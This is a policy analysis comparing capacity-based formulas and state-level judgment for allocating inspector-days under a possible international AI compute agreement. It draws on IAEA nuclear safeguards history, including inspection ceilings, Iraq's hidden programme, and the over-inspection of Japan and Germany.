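# Capacity-based versus state-level judgment in allocating AI verification effort

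## Inspection effort in an AI agreement and two rules for sharing it out

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others follow the rules. Inspectors visiting data centres would do much of the checking, but there would be too few of them to look at everything, so somebody would have to decide how much of their time each country gets. A formula could assign more inspection to countries with more computing power. Alternatively, the inspectorate could judge each country as a whole, including how it has behaved under the agreement and how much it lets inspectors see, and send more people where there is more reason for doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected civilian nuclear plants for over sixty years, started with something close to a formula and has moved towards judging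 whole states. Its experience is the main evidence on how the two approaches work in practice.

No such agreement on AI is in force, though people with some influence have begun to ask for the means to make one. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed US legislation that would set speed limits on AI that improves itself and place outside evaluators inside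 companies. He thinks halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. By 7 December, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he held that the US should pause only if China does too. He put the chances as "very low" but thought it worth trying.

Governments have done less. The American and Chinese presidents ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). They did set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and neither quoted passage mentions inspection. The White House also has an accord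 with six AI companies on internal controls and audits, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no other state is party to it.

### What inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), adapts an IAEA framework for AI. A state first declares what its large data centres are doing. Inspectors then check that the declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models have whatever properties the agreement requires, such as a passing result on a safety test. They also check that the known data centres are not doing anything else, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. The framework covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several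 months.

Inspectors check known data centres through compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a thirty-day month. The operator keeps a register of how it used them, and inspectors test the entries, for instance by re-running part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the hours still unverified are too few for a forbidden training run, the site passes the check. Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but warned that it is harder to make than it sounds because most ways of telling what a chip has been doing leave a margin of error. The low-tech part is more promising, since inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are, provided that states let them in.

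To find hidden clusters, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, while a covert data centre may be hard to spot. Distributed training also spreads one training run over many sites, so several modest clusters can do the work of a big one. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could take part in such a run, so inspectors may have to watch many fairly small sites too.

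Better technology would relieve inspectors of some of this, but most of that technology needs years of development. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concluded in December in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. So inspector time would be scarcest in the agreement's early years.

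Computing power, or compute, is the usual measure, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the standard reasons. The most capable models require it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware fills large buildings, and outsiders can find it, count it and, if necessary, withhold it. They can do none of this with data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Few companies have enough compute to train such models, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Electrical power can also be measured, but Baker and colleagues point out that it has many more uses than AI chips do.

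A state that wants to cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. This is only roughly true because a state might combine small violations of several kinds. If a hidden cluster would go unnoticed anyway, inspectors achieve very little by spending extra days recounting chips at declared sites.

### Effort and intensity

Inspection effort is the inspector time and other resources that an inspectorate uses on a state or a site. Its basic unit is the inspector-day, which the IAEA calls a person-day of inspection. One inspector-day is one inspector with access to a site for up to eight hours in a day, so three inspectors who spend four days at a data centre use twelve inspector-days. This measure excludes the work of analysts at headquarters who read declarations and satellite images, which a full comparison between states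 would have to add.

Nuclear safeguards show how limited inspection resources can be. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* (2021), the IAEA had about 270 inspectors for 175 comprehensive agreements, or about one and a half inspectors per agreement. Its verification budget for 2020 was around 148 million euros. An AI inspectorate would probably have fewer countries with large clusters to cover, but it would begin with no trained staff.

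Inspection intensity is how heavily inspection weighs on the inspected state. It depends on at least four things, which are the number of visits, their length, the depth of access (a walk past the racks, a count of the chips, a look at the code), and how much notice the operator gets. The same effort can produce different intensities. Twenty-four inspector-days could cover two four-day visits by a team of three, announced a month ahead, or twenty-four unannounced one-day visits by a lone inspector. Travel aside, the two plans cost the same, but they give the operator very different chances of hiding something.

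Advance notice also weakens a check on what chips are doing more than it weakens a chip count. With a week's warning, an operator can stop a forbidden training run and load a permitted one, but would find it much harder to move ten thousand chips out of the building without leaving a trace.

Attempts to quantify intensity are recent. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, whether inspectors are independent of the parties, whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or reject them, the provision for states' own monitoring by "national technical means" such as satellites, and the number of phases of a weapon's life that the checks cover. They weighted the number of mechanisms and the depth of access most heavily. START I, the 1991 treaty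 between the United States and the Soviet Union on strategic nuclear arms, scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attributed to the politics of the negotiation.

Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves and built a tool that lets readers change them. A bigger problem for dividing up inspectors is that the score rates a treaty, so every party to it gets the same number. The score also leaves out how often inspectors come, how long they stay and how much warning they give, which an inspectorate can vary from one state to the next once the treaty is signed. These may be most of what it can vary, since Wan and colleagues found weaker verification in agreements among many states and expect that AI agreements will seldom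 grant deep access.

### The IAEA in outline

The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. It calls this checking "safeguards". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors verify that the declaration is correct (the material is there in the stated amounts) and complete (no material is undeclared). According to a U.S. Department of Energy booklet, inspectors worked almost entirely on declared material until the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, they uncovered a large undeclared weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1992 their findings in North Korea did not match its declaration and pointed to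 hidden plutonium. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states enter voluntarily. A state that adopts it reports much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and uranium mining. It also grants "complementary access", which lets inspectors go beyond their ordinary inspections to look for undeclared material and activities.

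The parallel between nuclear safeguards and AI verification is close for hidden sites and looser for known ones. If a state takes plutonium from a declared store, inspectors can find that some is missing, but a chip that has spent a month on a forbidden training run is still in its rack, so counting chips would not reveal the misuse.

### The two rules

Let C be a state's installed compute, the total AI computing power of the chips in its data centres, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Let E be the number of inspector-days the state receives in a year, and B the total number the inspectorate has for all states.

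**Capacity-based allocation** fixes E by formula from what the state has installed:

E = B × f(C) / (the sum of f(C) over all states)

The parties agree in advance on one function f for all states. In the simplest case, f(C) = C, so a state with a tenth of the world's compute gets a tenth of the inspector-days. Other choices of f would make inspection rise more slowly than compute or begin only above a threshold.

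**State-level judgment** sets E partly by an assessment of the state as a whole:

E = B × g(C, R, T) / (the sum of g(C, R, T) over all states)

Here R is the state's compliance record and T is its transparency. The function g may be an explicit formula or the considered opinion of a group of analysts. The second is closer to what the IAEA does under its state-level concept.

Both rules take compute into account, but state-level judgment may assign different effort to states with equal compute, while capacity-based allocation always assigns them the same effort. In the formula, C can include only the compute that inspectors know about, so a hidden cluster adds nothing to a state's share.

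Suppose two hypothetical states have 500,000 H100-equivalents each, and an inspectorate has 1,000 inspector-days to divide between them. State A admits inspectors on a day's notice, and its register of chips has matched every count. State B's import records show 12,000 more H100s than inspectors have found, and it has twice postponed a visit to a warehouse that might hold them. The simple formula gives each state 500 days. If the inspectorate assumes that the missing chips exist and adds them to B's total, B gets 506 days and A gets 494. The change is small because 12,000 chips are only 2.4% of B's 500,000. Yet by Baker and colleagues' definition, they would be enough for a large-scale cluster, and nobody would be monitoring it.

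An inspectorate free to use its judgment might give B 700 days and A 300, because the extra days would go to a definite question about specific chips. But the chips may have burned out, or a clerk may have entered a shipment twice, and B will complain that it is being punished before anyone has proved anything. A would also get 200 fewer days of inspection than under the formula, so if its openness is a pretense, it would have more room to cheat. How much weight to give B's gap depends on how often honest states have similar gaps in their records. If most do, the gap is weak evidence and should move few inspectors.

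### Capability, record and transparency

Arguments about the two rules tend to run together what a state could do, what it has done, and what it lets inspectors see.

A state's capability is what it could do. Installed compute is the usual proxy for capability, but it is imperfect because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction. A state with few chips at home may therefore be able to train a large model abroad. Capability is also not evidence of intent. States A and B have the same capability.

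A state's compliance record is what past inspections, reports and unresolved questions show about its conduct under an agreement. This is narrower than its history. South Africa, for example, dismantled its nuclear weapons programme before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The programme did not violate the treaty, so it was not part of South Africa's compliance record, but an inspector should still take it into account.

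Transparency is the information and access a state gives inspectors, whatever its intentions. A state with a terrible compliance record can still be transparent, as Libya was when it agreed in 2003 to disclose a secret nuclear programme and let inspectors verify its elimination. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even the location or capacity of a data centre may reveal strategic secrets, so a state that follows every rule might still want to limit inspectors' access.

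However, a state's compliance record depends on its transparency, because the record is only as informative as the access inspectors had. Iraq's undeclared programme, for example, lay outside the declared material on which inspectors at the time spent nearly all their effort. An agreement can also make a lack of openness a breach. Baker and colleagues mention two ways to do this. The parties can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has violated the substance of the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or they can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. State B's two postponed visits are otherwise just a reason to wonder about the warehouse, but under such a clause they might go straight into its compliance record.

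## Allocation by installed capacity

The IAEA has had a capacity formula since the early 1970s, but uses it to limit inspections rather than allocate them. The formula is in paragraphs 78 to 80 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which appears in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). It sets the maximum amount of routine inspection the IAEA may carry out at a plant each year, based on the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material it handles.

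### The nuclear ceilings

A plant's size, E, is its inventory or its annual throughput, whichever is greater. Throughput is the amount the plant would send out in a year at its nominal capacity, so running below capacity does not reduce it. E is measured in effective kilograms, which give more weight to material closer to weapons grade. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A tonne at 4%, about the level in ordinary power-reactor fuel, comes to 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90% comes to 810.

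If E is five or less, the IAEA may make one routine inspection a year. For larger plants the yearly maximum is:

- for a reactor or a sealed store, one sixth of a man-year;
- for any other plant with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, 30 × √E man-days, but never less than 1.5 man-years;
- for every other plant, one third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days.

A man-day is an inspector-day, and a man-year is 300 man-days. The table below gives some worked examples of the ceilings. The fuel plant in the last row handles 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment.

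| Plant | E (effective kilograms) | Ceiling (inspector-days a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | any above 5 | 50 |
| Plutonium plant | 100 | 450 |
| Plutonium plant | 900 | 900 |
| Plutonium plant | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Plant making ordinary reactor fuel | 800 | 420 |

The square-root formula alone would give the smallest plutonium plant 300 days, so the minimum of 1.5 man-years (450 days) applies, as it does for any such plant with E below 225. A reactor gets 50 days regardless of size. Its fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count and seal, while a plutonium plant handles powders and solutions from which someone could take a little at a time.

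These are ceilings, and paragraph 78 obliges the IAEA to keep routine inspection to the minimum that effective safeguards require. Paragraph 81 lists what it must consider in choosing the actual number, including how well the state keeps its accounts. A plutonium plant with a ceiling of 900 days might receive 400. The ceiling covers only routine inspections. If the IAEA finds a state's information inadequate, it may make additional special inspections after consulting the state. The IAEA and the state can also agree on a different maximum if the IAEA's board finds the change reasonable.

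INFCIRC/153 is not quite capacity-based allocation, because it does not tie its ceilings to the number of inspectors available. If the ceilings for all states came to 20,000 inspector-days and the inspectorate had 10,000, something else would have to determine which states received less than their ceilings. One simple fix would be to turn the ceilings into an allocation rule by giving every state the same fraction of its ceiling, in this case half.

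An older, cruder IAEA system, dating from 1965, limited the number of visits to a reactor rather than the days inspectors spent there. A reactor with up to one effective kilogram got no routine inspections, one with up to five got one visit a year, and each further five kilograms added another visit, up to twelve a year. Above 60 kilograms, inspectors had a right of access at all times. Even under this system, the IAEA had to consider whether the state could reprocess spent fuel, which is a fact about the state rather than the reactor.

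### One large site or several small ones

The square root applies to each plant separately, so dividing the same material among more plants raises the total ceiling. A plutonium plant with E = 3,600 has a ceiling of 1,800 days. If the state moves the material into four equal plants, each has E = 900 and a ceiling of 900 days, which doubles the total to 3,600. In general, splitting a plant into n equal parts multiplies the ceiling by √n, and by more than that once the parts are small enough for the 450-day minimum to apply. Thirty-six plants of 100 effective kilograms each would have a combined ceiling of 16,200 days, nine times that of the single plant.

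Some increase in inspection is reasonable when a state divides its capacity among four plants, because inspectors have to check the entrances and records at each one and travel between them. It is less clear that four plants need exactly twice as much inspection as one, but the rule at least gives a state that wants fewer inspectors a reason to put its capacity in one place, where it is easier to monitor.

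An AI agreement could avoid the effect by taking the square root of each state's total compute, so that moving chips within a country would not change the amount of inspection. But the amount would still depend on how chips were divided between countries. A company with 400,000 H100-equivalents in one country would attract half as much inspection as it would if it spread them equally over four countries with no other compute. A formula proportional to compute avoids both problems.

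If the formula applies to each site separately, the parties also have to agree on what a site is. Four halls on one campus could count as one site or as four, and with a square-root formula that choice alone changes the ceiling by a factor of two.

### The case for a formula

Because a formula is predictable, a government can work out its inspection burden before it signs, and a data centre operator can plan for escorts and interruptions. A government that intends to cheat can also work out the burden. The IAEA therefore makes some routine inspections at random and without notice, so that a state knows roughly how many days of inspection it will get but not which days.

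A capacity formula is also harder to politicise. The inspectorate does not have to declare one government less trustworthy than another, and no government can lobby for a friendlier assessment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for numerical limits on AI training, which avoid disputes about what vaguer wording means. It cites as precedent the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The parties will still argue over the choice of f, the unit of compute and the definition of a site, since each can calculate in advance which version suits it. But they have this argument once, during the negotiation, rather than every year.

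The strongest argument for allocating inspections by installed capacity is that it matches effort to the size of the possible violation. A state with 500,000 chips can do more harm by breaking the rules than a state with 500, so it should get more inspection. How much more depends on the violation inspectors are trying to catch.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their monitoring features. If a fraction p of the chips at a site have been tampered with, and the test never misses a tampered chip, the chance of missing all of them in n random tests is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Inspectors would need 29 tests if 1,000 of 10,000 chips had been tampered with, and 299 if it were 1,000 of 100,000.

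When the dangerous violation has a fixed size, the work of finding it rises almost in proportion to the size of the site, but when it is a fixed share of the site, the work hardly rises at all, because 29 tests will find a 10% violation in a building of any size. AI looks closer to the fixed-size case, since the number of chips that a forbidden training run needs does not depend on how many other chips are in the building. Each site also takes a fixed amount of time, because inspectors have to get there, pass security and read the register before they test anything. This suggests giving each site a fixed number of inspection days plus a number proportional to its compute. The IAEA's formula for ordinary fuel plants has this form, which fits the problem better than a square-root formula does.

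### What AI proposals settle

Proposals for AI inspection mostly concern which sites inspectors should watch. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. It would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a cluster that large. States would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and update it at least every 90 days.

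The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training runs, so a cluster small enough to avoid registration would be too slow to help much with cheating. Some clusters above the threshold may still be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

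Declared clusters would be continuously verified on site by inspectors, cameras, power measurements or other means, which could take many people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States. If one in ten held a covered cluster, and each of those needed one inspector every working day, the United States alone would need about 540 inspectors, twice as many as the IAEA had worldwide. The draft does not require an inspector at every site, but without a large staff the inspectorate would have to choose where to send people, and the draft has no rule for dividing them among states.

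The agreement does have two provisions that affect how verification effort is allocated. The first allows verification to differ between clusters according to how likely each is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A data centre that used to train frontier models might get more monitoring, and a military one might admit fewer foreigners and rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues concede that this could damage the agreement if parties see it as unfair. The second provision limits challenge inspections, which follow up credible information about a suspected site, to 20 a year in any one party's territory. This limit is not based on capacity, since it is the same for the United States as for a country with a single data centre. A large state with many suspicious sites would therefore reach it long before a small one.

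Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would inspect only the largest clusters. This would keep the burden low and protect trade secrets, and he expects frontier AI to involve only five to ten of the biggest companies. He also contrasts an agency that monitors firms and facilities with one that certifies whole jurisdictions by checking that each state regulates its own companies properly. He does not explore how this choice affects allocation. If the agency inspects facilities, a state's share of effort depends on how many large clusters it has. If it certifies jurisdictions, much of the work is reading laws and auditing regulators, which takes about as long for a small country as for a large one.

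Using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. For AI they propose continuous monitoring, for example of power grids and chip exports, backed by on-site inspections. Inspectors would routinely visit "top-tier facilities" and would inspect other sites when a state asked or when the data showed an anomaly. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful patron.

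This division of labour is promising because routine visits could follow a formula while the rest followed evidence. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not define the top tier or say how many days to hold back for anomalies. They do give a reason to expect that inspection days will be scarce, which is that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

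A rule that covers only the largest clusters encourages states to split them up, whereas the IAEA's square-root rule discourages splitting a site because it brings more inspectors. Pieces below the size threshold get no inspectors, and distributed training lets them go on working together. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or networked to share a workload. They also forbid states to break up clusters to avoid the rule, but inspectors would still have to find the pieces.

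*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that just over 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Inspecting only these sites would therefore miss nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute.

### Compute by country

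The latest national figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, as reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The United States has obtained 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022, and its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the world's compute measured by performance, but about 18% measured by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips.

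If acquisitions are a fair stand-in for installed compute and the formula is f(C) = C, an inspectorate with 1,000 inspector-days would spend 720 in the United States, 100 in China and 180 in the rest of the world. American negotiators might object to getting more than seven times as many inspector-days as China. If f were the square root of each country's total, the ratio would fall to about 2.7 to one. Each side would probably consider the formula that gives it fewer inspections more scientific.

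The choice of unit matters nearly as much. China would get about 180 of the same 1,000 days if the formula counted chips, and about 100 if it counted performance. It would get about 50 if the days were split equally among Liang's top 60 sites, because it has three of them. Performance is the better guide to what a state could train, but chip numbers are a better guide to some of the verification work, since checking a serial number takes as long for a slow chip as for a fast one. A formula could use both, with one term for counting hardware and another for checking what the hardware does.

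Estimates of world capacity are rough: Stanford HAI puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Liang's figures imply about 44 million by July 2026. Growth probably explains much of the gap, but the two estimates may also count different things. The national shares rest on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that combines such records with data on domestic production to estimate where chips are. Estimates like these could support a negotiation and help inspectors notice a false declaration. But an inspectorate would need registers it had checked to set the annual allocation, because a state that disliked its share would dispute any estimate.

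Installed compute also includes many chips that have little to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. It converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of Stanford HAI's world total. Under a purely proportional formula, most inspectors would therefore go to data centres doing ordinary commercial work.

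That is not necessarily a waste, since an operator might switch those chips to a forbidden training run, but some chips could be switched more easily than others. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables can limit a cluster to running finished models. An agreement could follow the IAEA, which treats reactors and plutonium plants differently, and set a low flat ceiling on inspection for sites whose cabling rules out large-scale training and a higher one, rising with compute, for the rest. Inspectors would then have to keep checking the cables.

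### Host, owner and user

So far C has meant the chips in a state's data centres. But a chip may be hosted in one country, owned by a company in a second and used by a customer in a third. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, parties would generally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, but those states could still rent chips located in member states over the internet. The draft's commentary suggests banning such rentals if necessary.

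Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, and other American companies own some of the rest. The United States therefore has a very large share whether the formula counts by location or by ownership. But a small country whose only large data centres belong to an American cloud company might be a significant AI power by location and have almost nothing by ownership.

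Location is the natural basis for allocating inspectors, because they have to go where the chips are and need the host's permission to get in. The host can also seize the building in a crisis, whereas a foreign customer can use the chips only until someone cuts the connection. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise makes each party responsible for the clusters and training runs within its jurisdiction, and it keeps chips under monitoring when foreigners use them remotely.

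The location of chips is weak evidence of who is cheating. Suppose a laboratory in one state rents 50,000 H100-equivalents in another and secretly starts a forbidden run. Under a formula based on location, inspectors would go to the right building and may well catch the run. But the laboratory's own state, which might have ordered the run, would get no extra attention. To see what that state can do, the inspectorate would need a register of large customers as well as a register of chips.

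### Algorithms and growth

The same chips can train more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a dangerous model that takes 9,000 chips today would take 3,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

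If better algorithms reach every state, everyone's chips become more useful by the same factor, and each state keeps the same share of inspectors under a proportional or square-root formula. But the total amount of inspection has to grow, even if nobody installs more chips. In the sampling example, inspectors needed 299 tests to find 1,000 bad chips among 100,000. If a forbidden run needs only a third as many chips, they have to look for 333, which takes about 900 tests. A budget fixed in the treaty would therefore soon be too small. Thresholds also go out of date. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes letting an international agency lower the permitted amount of computation to compensate for better algorithms, and the threshold for inspection would have to fall with it.

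Algorithmic improvements that do not reach every state are a bigger problem for a formula. If one state keeps a threefold improvement secret, its chips are equivalent to three times the number in the register, and C does not reflect this. Inspectors would have to learn about the improvement from people, code or intelligence agencies.

Capacity also grows quickly. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. New additions have recently grown more slowly than in the 2023 surge. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An agreement that restricted chip production would slow growth further.

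At Emberson's rate, total compute would grow by about a third in the 90 days between updates of the register that Scher and colleagues propose. An allocation made each January would be badly out of date by December, particularly for a state building faster than the rest. Quarterly updates would fix most of this. Suppose a state with a tenth of the world's compute doubles its capacity in one quarter while everyone else grows by a third. Its share rises to about 14%, so for three months at most it would get 10% of the inspectors when it should get 14%. The inspectorate could react even sooner, because the draft also requires 14 days' notice and prior approval before anyone moves AI chips, so it would know about declared chips before they arrived.

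## The criticism that the IAEA over-inspected Japan and Germany

Because nuclear safeguards matched inspection to capacity, the IAEA sent many inspectors to countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which had large nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons. Critics have long complained that the agency spent too much of its time there and too little in the few countries that might build a bomb. The complaint became much harder to dismiss in 1991, when inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden while passing inspections.

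The shares of inspection effort quoted for the 1980s and early 1990s are difficult to check. The IAEA lists each country's inspector-days in its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, but it marks the report "for official use only" and sends it only to governments. Some later reports have leaked. *Safeguards in the Spotlight* (Hibbs 2013) recounts that reporters had the report for 2012 within a day of the start of the board meeting that received it. The reports for 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019 later appeared on the blog Arms Control Law. They show where inspectors went in those four years, long after the criticism arose.

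The leaked 2012 figures also prompted the opposite complaint. People on Twitter compared the 1,356 calendar-days the IAEA spent in Iran with the 180 it spent in France, and one of them said the attention to Iran showed bias. Hibbs considered such comparisons misleading. France, which has nuclear weapons, only volunteers a list of plants, and the IAEA picks a few of them to inspect. In 2014 it picked three of 17, according to its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015).

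### Why inspectors went where the material was

Until the 1990s, the IAEA planned its inspections plant by plant and applied the same criteria in every state with a comprehensive agreement. The criteria start from the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. Inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing within one month for plutonium already separated from spent fuel, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural uranium.

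The deadlines largely determine how often inspectors come. A store of separated plutonium needs about twelve checks a year, while a store of natural uranium needs one. The calculation depends on how much material a state declares and in what form, not on who governs the state or what else it might be doing. A country that recycles plutonium from dozens of reactors will therefore get far more inspection than a country with one small research reactor and a secret enrichment plant.

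Inspection effort still depended heavily on the type of plant in 2018. In states under integrated safeguards, the reduced set of inspections for states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA spent an average of five inspector-days on each power reactor. It spent 45 on each reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 67 on each enrichment plant. Japan has reprocessing and enrichment plants and many reactors, so almost any rule based on equipment would send it many inspectors.

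### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its declared programme was small and centred on Tuwaitha, a site near Baghdad with two research reactors. Inspectors visited regularly, checked the reactor fuel against Iraq's records, and found nothing missing.

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq than an ordinary safeguards agreement does. During 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. It had gone furthest with electromagnetic separation and was installing the equipment at Tarmiya. It had also worked on gas centrifuges and the design of a weapon. Some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had not been entitled to visit.

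The uniform criteria had worked as designed. Iraq declared little material, so it got little inspection, and the material it declared was where it was supposed to be. Moving some inspectors from Japan to Iraq would not have told the IAEA anything about Tarmiya, because under the rules of the time they would have gone to the same Iraqi reactors and counted the same fuel, even if they had visited every week.

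Extra inspection days at declared sites in Iraq would have had some value against its crash programme, though not against the much larger hidden one. Iraq started the crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990, planning to remove highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb. The war stopped it. Months could pass between inspections of that fuel, and Iraq was counting on having a bomb, or at least the material for one, before anyone could respond. More frequent inspections would have left it less time.

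### How far effort still followed size

The IAEA spent the next two decades developing ways to judge each state as a whole. Robertson (2016), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, tested whether this had changed where inspectors went. Robertson ran a multivariable linear regression on the country data for 2013 and 2014 to estimate how much of the variation between states several factors could explain together. The size of a state's safeguarded nuclear industry explained much of the variation in both cost and inspector-days, and the relationship was nearly linear. Robertson concluded that the IAEA still allocated its resources in a largely "uniform" way.

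This is surprising if inspection effort is supposed to follow the ways a state could get material for a bomb. A country with forty similar reactors has more places from which to take spent fuel than a country with one, but it would still need only one secret reprocessing plant, so it does not have forty times as many routes to a bomb. If inspectors were mainly trying to cover routes, effort should rise more slowly than the size of the industry.

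A regression describes the general pattern, which individual states may not fit. The table below shows four countries' shares of total cost, meaning the regular-budget spending that the IAEA attributes to particular states, including work at headquarters. The 2014 figures come from the report already mentioned, the 2015 figures from IAEA (2016), the 2018 figures from IAEA (2019), and the 2019 figures from the IAEA's report on that year.

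| State | Cost 2014 | Cost 2015 | Cost 2018 | Cost 2019 | Inspector-days 2014 | Inspector-days 2015 | Inspector-days 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17.0% | 17.7% | 15.1% | 16.2% | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| Germany | 6.2% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Canada | 5.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Iran | 11.5% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% | 22.9% | 27.5% | 14.7% |

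Japan's share of all inspector-days hardly changed, at about a fifth in each year. That is a lot for one country, but Japan also had 17% of the facilities under safeguards in 2018. The criticism fits Germany much less well. Germany had 9% of the facilities and got 5% of the inspector-days, so it was inspected less than its number of facilities would suggest. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, also inspects German facilities, but the IAEA's figures do not include its time.

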